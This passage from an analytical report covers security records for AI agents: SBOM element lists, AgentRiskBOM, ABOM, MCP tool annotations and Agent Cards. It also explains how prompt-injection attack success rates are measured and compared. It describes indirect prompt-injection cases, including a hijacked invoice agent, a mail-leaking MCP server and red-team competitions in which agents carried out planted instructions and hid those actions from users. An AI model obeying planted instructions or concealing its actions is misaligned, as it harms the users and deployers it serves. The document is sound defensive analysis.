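*Security controls* are the safeguards in place. The group's general examples include encryption, access controls and authentication for programming interfaces. Its AI-specific examples include training against adversarial inputs, input and output filters, and controls against prompt injection in language models or agents built on them. The developer may also link to a guideline it followed. This field is little better than a free-text box for "security measures". Two developers could both write "prompt injection controls" even if one has a filter that stops nearly every attack and the other has a sentence in the system prompt asking the model to ignore suspicious instructions.

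*Security compliance* lists the cybersecurity standards and certifications that apply to the model or system, if the producer has obtained any. A buyer may need these for a contract. A security team can't use them to determine whether the version it is running has a particular flaw, and a certificate for a model may not cover tools that a deployer later connects to it.

*Cybersecurity policy information* is a link to the producer's security.txt, a file on a company's website that tells researchers how to report vulnerabilities. It is probably the easiest of the four to implement, because the file has a standard layout and CycloneDX's *Releases* says that version 1.6 added a place for its address. But an agent with parts from several companies needs several such links, and the group mentions only the producer of the model or system, so the publisher of an MCP server could easily be left out.

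*Vulnerability referencing* is a link to a database or repository that shows whether known vulnerabilities in the model or system are exploitable. The group wants it to help users decide whether to deploy a model where there is a known risk. A link has a real advantage over a list of vulnerabilities in the SBOM itself, because the developer can add a new vulnerability to the database without reissuing the SBOM. Its value depends on what is at the other end. If the link leads to records with package identifiers and affected versions, like OSV's entry for LiteLLM, software can check them every hour. If it leads to a web page of announcements, which the G7 wording also permits, a person has to read them. (VEX statements would be a better target.)

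The group says an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own, and that organisations must connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. It is therefore odd that the cluster doesn't require the linked information to be machine-readable.

### Why the G7 left out autonomy

None of the 50 elements records how far a system can act on its own. In its closing discussion, the working group says it considered an element for the level of decision-making or autonomy. It thought this might become more relevant as agentic AI develops, and that it could help people assess the impact of a damaging compromise. It decided against a separate element, and its only explanation is that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

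Leaving out a field for autonomy is understandable in a document that seven governments and the European Commission had to agree on, since the field might have seemed to prejudge their laws. But the security argument for leaving it out is weak. Suppose two email agents have the same model, software and data sources, but one drafts replies for a person to approve and the other sends them immediately. Their SBOMs could match in all 50 elements, yet a planted instruction would do far more damage through the second agent. A security team can't tell from national safety rules which of the two it is running.

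A better argument against the field, which the group doesn't make, is that a single "level of autonomy" would be hard to define and would lump together different powers. An agent might be allowed to edit any file but need approval to spend any money. Developers might do better to record each permission and approval point, which software can check, than to choose between "medium" and "high".

### A smaller list from Friedman and Leiserson

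Friedman and Leiserson (2026) made the sharpest criticism of the G7 list a month later in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman led work on SBOMs at both NTIA and CISA, so he knows better than most why they were widely adopted, but he is also naturally attached to the process that produced them.

Critics make three complaints about the G7 elements. The elements are explicitly not mandatory, so they can't serve as a minimum standard. Some, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are so open-ended that organisations would need to agree on definitions before they could fill them in consistently. And the G7 agencies wrote the list among themselves, whereas NTIA had brought software companies, open-source developers and researchers into its process.

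The weakest complaint is that the guidance is voluntary. CISA's 2026 list doesn't create new requirements either, yet Friedman and Leiserson treat its predecessor as the model to follow. Such lists usually become binding through laws or contracts that refer to them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers of digital products to provide an SBOM, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 guidance could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

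Open-endedness is a much more serious fault. If a contract required all 50 elements, a supplier could satisfy several with links to documentation. The group's examples for training properties, data usage and external references include such links, some of them to model cards. A deployer could then receive a complete SBOM for AI, much of which points to the same prose documents that are already hard for software to parse.

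Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with fewer fields, which they call "foundational". A developer would supply these in addition to a full SBOM of the AI system:

| | Foundational fields | Useful, but too difficult for now |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Name; version or date; location; integrity reference; sensitivity; licence; supplier; creator; supporting documentation | Origin; lineage; country of origin; processing history |
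| Model | Name; version; identifiers; integrity reference; licence; supplier; origin; lineage; supporting documentation | Role in the system |

An "integrity reference" is a hash or equivalent. The "supplier" is the organisation that directly provided the model or data, and the "origin" of a model is the organisation that first created it. Recording the two separately would help when a model that a company obtained from a public repository turns out to be a tampered copy.

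They want every field to be readily available to the supplier, useful for security and consistent between organisations. They are therefore cautious about data origin and lineage, which makers of the largest commercial models often treat as trade secrets, so the information will be missing for many of the most widely used models. They would still keep these fields in a specification and record the gaps as known unknowns, so their sample text for legislators lists all four difficult dataset fields among those an official should consider.

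The growth of ordinary SBOMs from seven fields to 17 in five years supports starting with a short list, since the agencies could demand more once the tools had improved. The gaps that Erfan and colleagues found in records generated from Hugging Face pages also support this approach, because a short list that developers complete would be more useful than a long one with many fields left blank.

The broader G7 list is still useful, especially for agents. Half of Friedman and Leiserson's 18 foundational fields describe datasets, but a poisoned tool description or an excessive permission would not show up in any of them. Their set also lacks a link to known vulnerabilities and a security contact. Both could meet their three tests, since a supplier knows its own contact address and can give it in a standard form. The G7 list also includes data flow, which a list of separate components cannot replace.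 A sensible minimum for agents would combine Friedman and Leiserson's model fields with the security.txt link, a link to machine-readable vulnerability records, and a properly typed data-flow field.

Patterno's *Technical Implementation of an SBOM for AI (SBOM4AI)* (2026) lists a public tender from Bonn for an implementation of the G7 elements that generates the SBOM automatically. This work may soon show which elements are practical. If a contractor can fill in "security controls" for two different systems and get comparable answers, the complaint about open-ended fields will be much weaker.

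### How much of an agent the three lists cover

The gaps are easiest to see part by part. The comparison assumes that a developer supplies what each list calls for and nothing more.

| Part of the agent | CISA and partners | G7 | Friedman and Leiserson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the full SBOM |
| Model | As an ordinary component | 13 elements | Nine fields |
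| System prompt | Optional, as a non-code file | No element | No field |
| Tools and MCP servers | Software needed to run the agent | Components and data flow; no tool descriptions | Connecting software, through the full SBOM |
| Memory | Database software | Database; possibly the contents, as a dataset | Database software; data for retrieval, as a dataset |
| Credentials and permissions | No | "Access controls", only as an example of a safeguard | No |

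All three would have covered LiteLLM, because it is ordinary software. Friedman and Leiserson say that the SBOM should cover agent infrastructure, middleware and the software that connects tools. The entry for memory is more doubtful than it looks. They include data that a system retrieves while it is running, but an email agent's inbox changes with every message, so a hash of its contents would soon be useless. They admit that even a shared document collection is hard to hash.

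They also acknowledge that a bill of materials cannot fully capture an agent's state at any given moment, because an agent may start up for a single task, act with delegated authority, call outside tools and cease to exist when the task is finished. Frequent snapshots, which CISA and its partners suggest for cloud software, could keep the list of tools current. Even then, the list would show only that the agent has an email tool, and the deployer would still need to know whether the agent can send a message without asking.

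## Recording what an agent is allowed to do

Suppose two companies install the same release of a coding agent, with the same model, packages and tools. The first company runs it in an isolated environment and gives it a login that can only read one code repository. The second lets it use a senior engineer's login, which can also change the live website. Their SBOMs are identical, but an instruction planted in a project file could do far more damage at the second company. The two agents differ in their *delegated authority*, meaning everything an agent may read, remember, change, send or pass on to other agents.

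Borrowed logins of this kind do occur. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, relays accounts from its members in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). In some private equity firms, assistants log in to email and document systems with a partner's credentials. In some insurance companies, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs show those decisions as the adjusters' own. The foundation calls the practice widespread but names no firms and gives no counts.

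Permissions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Chu calls this "semantic privilege escalation". For example, an agent may be allowed to read a salary file and to post in the company chat, though nobody intended it to publish the salaries. Software that checks each action separately would allow both steps. A reviewer is more likely to notice the problem if one record lists everything the agent can do.

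### The ten groups of AgentRiskBOM

A proposal from June 2026 sets out such a record in some detail. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, describe a format that adds delegated authority to existing bills of materials. It links to an agent's SBOM and AIBOM instead of copying them, and has ten groups of fields of its own:

| Group | Main fields | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business | Who answers for the agent, and whether it runs on live systems |
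| Model | Provider, name, version, hosting, link to an AIBOM | Whether a warning about a model applies |
| Prompt policy | Hashes of the prompts, change control, trusted inputs, defences against injection | Whether someone has altered the agent's instructions |
| Tools | Source, protocol, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | What each tool can change, and who supplied it |
| Memory and data | Document sources, sensitivity, retention period, retrieval logs | What an attacker could steal or poison |
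| Orchestration | Framework, maximum number of steps, access to code, browser and network, sandboxing | How far a hijacked agent could get |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approval points, emergency stop | What happens without a person |
| Inter-agent links | Delegation, shared memory, trust boundaries, how identity passes from one agent to the next | Whether another agent can borrow this one's powers |
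| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and memory writes | Whether investigators could reconstruct an incident |
| Provenance | Generating tool, code version, date, signature, links to other records | Where the record came from |

The prompt group uses a hash to show that a system prompt has changed without revealing its contents, so a developer can disclose the change without giving away a trade secret. The format also hashes tool descriptions, which would reveal if a publisher changed them without announcing it.

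People filling in a record can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another record. This helps with agents that have no long-term memory or never call other agents. A developer could mark the approval fields as unknown and leave them for the deployer to complete. Dutta and Moharir also count credential scope (what the agent's logins give access to) among their fields, although their summary of the ten groups doesn't show which group it belongs to. Credential scope deserves a prominent place because it is the main difference between the two coding agents above.

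### The risk score and the comparison of versions

A small program reads the record and calculates a score out of 100 from six inputs:

- the agent's autonomy level
- the highest risk tier among its tools
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to the outside world
- how long its memory persists
- "governance weakness", which rises if, for example, a high-risk tool has no approval step, logging is missing, there is no emergency stop, anyone can change the prompts or the credentials are too broad

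The paper doesn't give the weights. It also uses labels such as A3 for autonomy and T4 for tools without defining the levels, so two developers could easily assign different tiers to the same tool.

A second program compares two versions of a record and reports the changes. It looks for what Dutta and Moharir call "authority drift", in which an agent gains powers while its model, code and packages stay the same. An administrator might connect a tool that can write files, for instance, or switch off an approval step. A company could run the comparison before each release and hold any release that extends the agent's powers until someone has reviewed it.

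A third program uses fixed rules to recommend safeguards. If an agent can communicate externally, the program recommends approval before sending and a list of permitted domains. If an agent keeps sensitive data in persistent memory, it recommends safeguards such as retention limits and redaction. The simplicity of these rules is probably an advantage, because a reviewer can see which field caused each recommendation.

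### How much the evaluation shows

Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents. These included coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands, systems that answer questions from documents, such as PrivateGPT, and systems that coordinate several agents, such as AutoGen. All 13 records passed the format's validity check, and for every type of agent, an average of more than 75% of the fields in each layer were complete. The format's inventors can therefore use it to describe quite different designs. A harder test would be to have two people who had never seen the format each write a record for the same agent, then compare the results.

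They then compared AgentRiskBOM with older kinds of record on 16 "capability dimensions", giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as tool poisoning, memory leakage and missing approval, and checked which categories each kind of record would make visible.

| Kind of record | Dimensions covered, out of 16 | Relevant risk categories visible |
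|---|---|---|
| SBOM | 1.0 | 10.5% |
| AIBOM | 1.5 | 20.9% |
| Machine-learning bill of materials | 2.0 | Not reported |
| AgentRiskBOM | 14.0 | 100% |

The gap is real, but these numbers make it look more important than it is. AgentRiskBOM fully covers 13 of the 16 dimensions, and by the paper's scoring the older formats don't cover those 13 at all. But two of the 13, a comparison of versions and a score for how well an incident could be reconstructed, are calculations that a program performs on a record. Someone could write a comparison program for SBOMs too.

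The 100% visibility figure has a similar explanation. Dutta and Moharir listed the fields a reviewer would need to notice each category of risk, then checked whether their own format contained them. For "unsafe external action" these include side effects and approval points, which AgentRiskBOM has because its designers already considered them important. Full visibility therefore shows that the format can express the risks they had in mind, but not that a reviewer would discover a flaw nobody had thought of. Dutta and Moharir also say that the scenarios don't test whether an attack works. A list of incidents compiled by other people would be a much better test.

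The comparison program was tested on records with up to three random changes each, such as adding a tool, raising the autonomy level or disabling a log. It found all 33 changes and gave each the correct type. This result was almost guaranteed, because the program compares typed fields and every change altered one. No test with harmless edits is reported, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The test also didn't cover changes to a running agent that aren't entered in its record.

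The scores were less stable. Dutta and Moharir built a second scorer with different weights and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents. The result was 0.73. With 13 agents and no ties, this means the two scorers' ranks for an agent typically differed by between two and three positions, which is close enough to decide which agents to review first.

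The two scorers agreed on only 46% of the labels (six agents out of 13), although there were just five labels to choose from. The first scorer put one agent in the "High" band (AutoGPT, with 71.0) and none in "Low" or "Critical", so the other 12 must have been in the two middle bands. Choosing at random between those two bands would give about the same agreement. Dutta and Moharir warn against overinterpreting the labels and recommend calibrating them with human reviewers. A buyer shouldn't write "no agent rated High" into a contract. The two scorers also read the same records, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that either measures real danger.

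The most useful finding about the agents themselves may be that they are hard to audit. Auditability scores averaged 34.6 out of 100 for coding agents and 21.0 for agents that answer questions from documents. Dutta and Moharir conclude that many agents have considerable powers but don't keep enough evidence to reconstruct an incident. They may well be right, but the scores come from records of open-source projects, not working installations. The deployer usually decides how long to keep logs, so some agents may have lost points because a field in the record was empty, even if the safeguard exists in practice.

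### The Agent Bill of Materials

Two months before AgentRiskBOM, Chu's survey of threats to agents proposed an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM) of 18 fields. It stays much closer to an ordinary SBOM:

| Component | Fields |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, weight hash or certificate, fine-tuning data, alignment method |
| Prompts and memory | Hash and origin of the system prompt, hash of the initial memory |
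| Tools and MCP servers | Name, version, hash, permissions, signature, date of last audit |
| Software packages | Name, version, licence, known vulnerabilities |

The system prompt's hash and origin are required, but the memory and weight hashes are optional. For a hosted model, Chu would replace the weight hash with a provider-issued certificate that ties the model's name to a particular version of the provider's service, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. The deployer would still have to trust the provider's claim.

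ABOM has no fields for autonomy, approval steps, credentials or logs, so, like the G7 list, it can't show whether an email agent asks before sending. But its permissions can be more informative than a risk tier. Chu's sample entry gives version 1.2.1 of a file server the permissions "read:/data" and "write:/tmp". A deployer can compare these with the folders the agent needs, but couldn't do that with the risk tier "T4" alone. A good security record would combine ABOM's exact permissions with AgentRiskBOM's approval points.

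Chu goes too far in claiming that attacks like the Postmark case, in which an MCP server leaked email through blind copies, are "structurally undetectable" without an ABOM. A hash in an ABOM would have shown that the server had changed, but every legitimate update also changes the hash. The permission to send email would have stayed the same. To detect the attack, someone would still have had to inspect the new version or notice the extra recipient in the outgoing mail.

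### What MCP tools declare about themselves

Agents and tools already exchange some metadata while they work. When an agent's software (the "client") asks an MCP server which tools it offers, the specification from the Model Context Protocol (2025) project has the server return each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The server may add annotations about the tool's behaviour. Four of them bear on security, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes their uses in a post from March:

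| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation step |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True | Check the output for planted instructions |

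The server's publisher writes the annotations, so a malicious server can declare a tool read-only and delete files with it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the protocol calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The official programming documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, tells clients never to base decisions about tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

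Clients lose little by following that advice. The four default values describe the worst case, so any annotation that departs from them makes a tool look safer, which is what an attacker would want. A client that ignores annotations from an untrusted server and applies the defaults will ask for some unnecessary confirmations but won't skip a necessary one. In practice, many servers publish no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

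Trust could also come from a registry, a directory where clients find MCP servers. *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, by the software vendor Stacklok, suggests that a curated registry should check annotations against a server's source code before listing it. Being listed isn't enough by itself, though. Chu cites a study that found 47 malicious servers on public registries, including some that stole credentials. A security record should therefore state whether the registry, the deployer or nobody checked a tool's annotations, and for which version.

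Even honest annotations describe one tool at a time. The March post gives the example of an email search tool, whose danger depends on what else the agent can use. Researchers have shown how an instruction planted in a Google Calendar event could reach an agent through a calendar server and then exploit a separate tool that runs code. A client could detect such combinations if tools declared whether they read private data, handle untrusted content or send data out, which together make up the "lethal trifecta". By March, five proposals for new annotations were open, including one on trust and sensitivity by authors at GitHub and OpenAI.

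The project has proposed some sensible questions for judging these ideas. One is what a client would do differently because of the annotation, which is close to the test that Nichols and colleagues set for fields in an agent bill of materials. Another is whether the annotation is a hint or a contract. If safety depends on the annotation being true, the project wants the restriction in the network, the login system or a sandbox instead. Developers can try out a field under a name of their own in a general-purpose area called "_meta", but other companies' clients will not be able to interpret it.

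The protocol's July 2026 revision made such restrictions easier to impose. Web requests must now carry the name of the tool in a header, where a gateway between agent and server can read it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A deployer could set the gateway to stop every call to a payment tool until a person approves it. The revision also changed how a server asks the user for confirmation during a call. The database company Supabase plans to use this before a query deletes data. This is useful with a trustworthy server, but a deployer can't rely on it as a safeguard because a malicious server wouldn't ask for confirmation.

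### What Agent Cards declare

Agents that communicate over the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) each publish an Agent Card, a JSON file at a standard web address. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required and optional fields. The ones most relevant to security are these:

| Field | Required | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, version | Yes | The publisher's own identification of the agent |
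| Interfaces | Yes | The addresses and protocols for reaching it |
| Capabilities | Yes | Technical features, such as push notifications |
| Skills | Yes | The tasks it offers, in the publisher's words |
| Security schemes | No | How a caller must log in |
| Signatures | No | A check for later changes to the card |

Several of these names could mislead a security team. "Capabilities" sounds like a list of what an agent can do, but it covers features of the connection. "Skills" is closer to such a list, but a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes the examples in that field as nearer to "product copy" than to documentation, because their purpose is to attract work. The skill "process refunds" could mean that an agent only drafts refunds or that it sends the money.

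The security schemes are even easier to misread. A sample card in Tyk's *A2A protocol* lists the permissions "flights:read" and "flights:write", which a caller must hold to use the agent. The agent's own access to the airline's systems could be much broader, and the card has no standard field for it. This omission is deliberate, since the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities without having to share their plans or how their tools work. That protects trade secrets, but a company handing over a task can't see what the other agent could do with its data.

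A signature lets a client check who published a card and whether it has changed since. The publisher puts the card into a fixed layout, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and signs the result. The client fetches the publisher's key and checks that the card still matches the signature. AG2's *Card signing* notes that the signature stays valid when a registry stores the card or passes it on, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only in transit. But cards don't have to be signed, and according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a client also needs a policy on whose signatures to accept. A card with a valid signature from a trusted company may still contain a false or outdated description.

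Version 1.0 renamed or moved several card fields, including those for security requirements, according to the notes in docs.rs' *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*. Google Cloud's field list follows the older layout. A program written for one layout could read a card in the other and treat the agent as requiring no login.

### A record for an invoice agent

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads messages sent to an invoices inbox, saves the attachments through a file server and prepares payments. A member of the finance team must approve each payment before it goes out. The following short record borrows ideas from both AgentRiskBOM and ABOM, but its field names and values are made up.

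| Field | Value | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| model | example-model 4.1 | To match warnings about the model |
| prompt_hash | 9c41… | To reveal a change of instructions |
| tools | mail-reader 3.0.4; file-manager-mcp 1.2.1; payment-connector 2.3.0 | To match later advisories by name and version |
| untrusted_input | Email from any sender | To show where an attacker can plant text |
| mail_access | Read: invoices inbox | To show that it can't read other inboxes or send mail |
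| file_access | Read and write: /invoices | To show what it could alter |
| payment_access | Prepare and send | To show the most damaging action |
| approval | Payments: required, finance team | To show which actions wait for a person |
| approval_enforced_by | Payment gateway | To show whether the agent could skip the step |
| acts_alone_on | Reading mail; saving files | To show what a hijacked agent could do at once |
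| credentials | Own account; tokens last 15 minutes | To separate its actions from an employee's |
| memory | Supplier names and bank details, 90 days | To show what a planted message could corrupt |
| delegation | None | To rule out hidden powers through other agents |
| logs | Tool calls and approvals, 12 months | To help reconstruct an incident |

The first three rows are a component list, and the rest describe authority. Now suppose that the finance team grows tired of approving hundreds of small payments and asks an administrator to switch the approval step off. The OpenID Foundation warns that people who face constant requests begin to approve them without looking, so the team may have a point. The change affects four fields:

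| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| model, prompt_hash, tools | As above | No change |
| approval | Payments: required, finance team | None |
| approval_enforced_by | Payment gateway | Not applicable |
| acts_alone_on | Reading mail; saving files | Reading mail; saving files; sending payments |
| logs | Tool calls and approvals, 12 months | Tool calls, 12 months |

An attacker now emails a convincing invoice with hidden instructions to pay it immediately into a new account. The payment would previously have waited for a person, who might have noticed the unfamiliar account number, but now the money leaves within seconds. The SBOM, the ABOM and the tools' MCP annotations are the same before and after the change, and an Agent Card that lists "process invoices" would be too. A program that compares the two security records would report the lost approval step before the new configuration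 went live, and AgentRiskBOM's scorer would raise the governance weakness.

The enforcement field matters almost as much as the approval. In this example, the payment gateway blocks the transfer whatever the model decides. If the only safeguard had been a sentence in the system prompt, approval would still have been recorded as "required", but a planted instruction could have led the agent to ignore it. Removing that sentence would also have changed the prompt's hash, and therefore the component list.

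The original arrangement also has a weakness in its file permission, which lets the agent overwrite documents in the invoices folder. If the finance team checks each payment against the copy stored there, an attacker could have the agent replace the real invoice with a false one and then request approval for a payment that matches it. The company could prevent this by giving approvers the original email or by letting the agent add files but never replace them. It could also reduce the number of approval requests without giving up the protection, by requiring approval only for new bank accounts and for payments above a set amount. The approval field would then need to hold those conditions, because a yes/no value could not show whether all payments need approval or only some.

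## Reporting how often attacks succeed

The invoice agent's record shows that anyone who can email it can plant instructions in what it reads, but not how often the agent would follow them. With LiteLLM, the version number was enough to identify the compromised software, because 1.82.7 contained malicious code and 1.82.6 didn't. Nobody has shown that any version of any current model resists every indirect prompt injection. Developers can therefore only report this weakness as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

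### Why there is no fixed version

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, treats the mixing of instructions and data as an old security problem in a new form. Programmers solved it for databases by sending commands and data separately, but current language models generally take both as one input. Training can make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, and filters can catch some attacks, but both only reduce how often attacks succeed.

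Testing can't show that the attack success rate has reached zero either. Hayum and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different outputs, and that neither attackers nor defenders can see where a model's decision boundaries lie. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Some safeguards outside the model, which the Frontier Model Forum calls deterministic controls, work every time if built correctly. For example, CaMeL, a research design, turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that planted text can't silently take over the commands. The invoice agent's payment gateway is a simpler example. A record can list such a control as on or off. Training, filters and classifiers are probabilistic, so the record for an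 agent that relies on them needs a measured attack success rate.

### The fields that make a rate interpretable

A bare "3.7%" tells a deployer almost nothing. The browser test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows what has to accompany the number. (Red-teamers are people who attack a system in order to find its flaws for the defenders.)

| Field | Value in the browser test | Why a reader needs it |
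|---|---|---|
| Agent version and configuration | Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Cowork software, extended thinking on | Another version or setting may have another rate |
| Attack set | Professional red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments kept out of training | Weak attacks make any agent look safe |
| Adapted to the defences | Yes, by Anthropic's description | Real attackers change what fails |
| Attempts per target | 10 | More attempts mean more successes |
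| Safeguards on | None in one run, "auto mode" in the other | The deployer may run neither |
| What counted as success | A program in the environment confirmed that the injection had worked | Stricter definitions give lower rates |
| Sample size | 129 scenarios, 1,290 attempts | Small samples can miss rare failures |
| Date | July 2026 | Attacks improve and products change |
| Tester | Anthropic | The developer has an interest in the result |
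| Result | No safeguards: 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios. Auto mode: none | |

How often attacks succeed depends on the model's configuration. Extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. A deployer who knew only the coding result would choose the wrong setting for a browser agent.

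The safeguards field can mislead too. Claude Cowork always runs probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and its optional auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's browser results give attack success rates only for the model with no safeguards (3.70%) and with all of them (0%), so neither figure applies to a customer who leaves auto mode off.

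The record should name the models and safeguards that the attacker practised on, rather than give only a yes/no value for adaptation. In the coding test, an attack tool called Shade trained against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios. A yes/no value would not show that the attacks had adapted to Opus 5's predecessors but not to Opus 5 itself.

An agent that does well against old attacks can still do badly against new ones. CAISI showed this with an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. It tested the agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent working on a legitimate task comes across planted instructions for a different one. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. With red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then developed new attacks on some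 of the user tasks and tested them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

CAISI also warns against averaging across different kinds of harm. The average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%, but the agent ran a malicious script far more often than it stole and deleted a user's files. A record should give a rate for each kind of action, because a deployer can disable some actions but not others.

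### How success and attempts are counted

The largest recent public test is a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with government institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

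In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Without the concealment rule, its reported rate would have been nearly twice as high. The definition of success can also vary within a paper. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human attacks counted only if the agent also finished the user's own task, while automated attacks didn't have to meet that condition.

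The attack success rate depends just as much on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 8,648 of these succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues reasonably divide by all attempts, but a developer could divide by submissions and also call the result an attack success rate.

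Attackers in the competition saw the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which gave them an advantage, but they were limited to a single turn. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

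1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each malicious email has a 2% chance of succeeding (*p* = 2%) and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds (*k* = 50) is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Published results usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a different Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

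| Test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is 2%, but if each scenario is attacked 50 times, at least one attempt would succeed in only about 44% of them.

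An average success rate can understate the risk to some deployers. In Anthropic's computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on and no safeguards. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate must have been about 7.5%. Based on the average, a deployer would expect about a 5% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the deployer's agent resembles the weak scenario, the chance is 54%.

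Attempts are also not always independent, because attackers learn from failures and their tenth attempt may be better than their first. In the competition, successful attacks on several models became more frequent at certain points. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective method and were reusing it. However, Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A record should therefore give measured success rates at two or three values of *k*, along with the number of scenarios broken, and use the formula only for rough estimates.

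### What zero successes can prove

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a real risk. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the test can't exclude with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an attack fails in all of 100 trials, its true success rate could still be 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

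The zero for Opus 5 with auto mode comes from ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. Repeated attempts on the same web page are not independent evidence, so it is safer to count scenarios. This gives an upper bound of 2.3% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.23% per attempt. Neither bound covers kinds of attack that nobody tried.

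Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a big collection of successful attacks may largely be one attack repeated. The competition's organisers removed exact duplicates, but small variations remained. One participant's template succeeded in 63 nearly identical versions, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The paper's confidence intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that call tools, are therefore probably too narrow. A record should include the number of distinct attacks and scenarios as well as the number of attempts.

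The same reasoning applies to a retest after a fix. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked, some failed against the same model. If an attack works half the time, one failed retest is weak evidence that the fix worked, while five failures in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. A developer who writes "fixed" should therefore also state how many times the attack failed afterwards.

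### Why rates from different developers rarely compare

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published rates, all from Gray Swan's tests:

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| "Very strong" attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| "Very strong" attacks, within 100 attempts | 63% |

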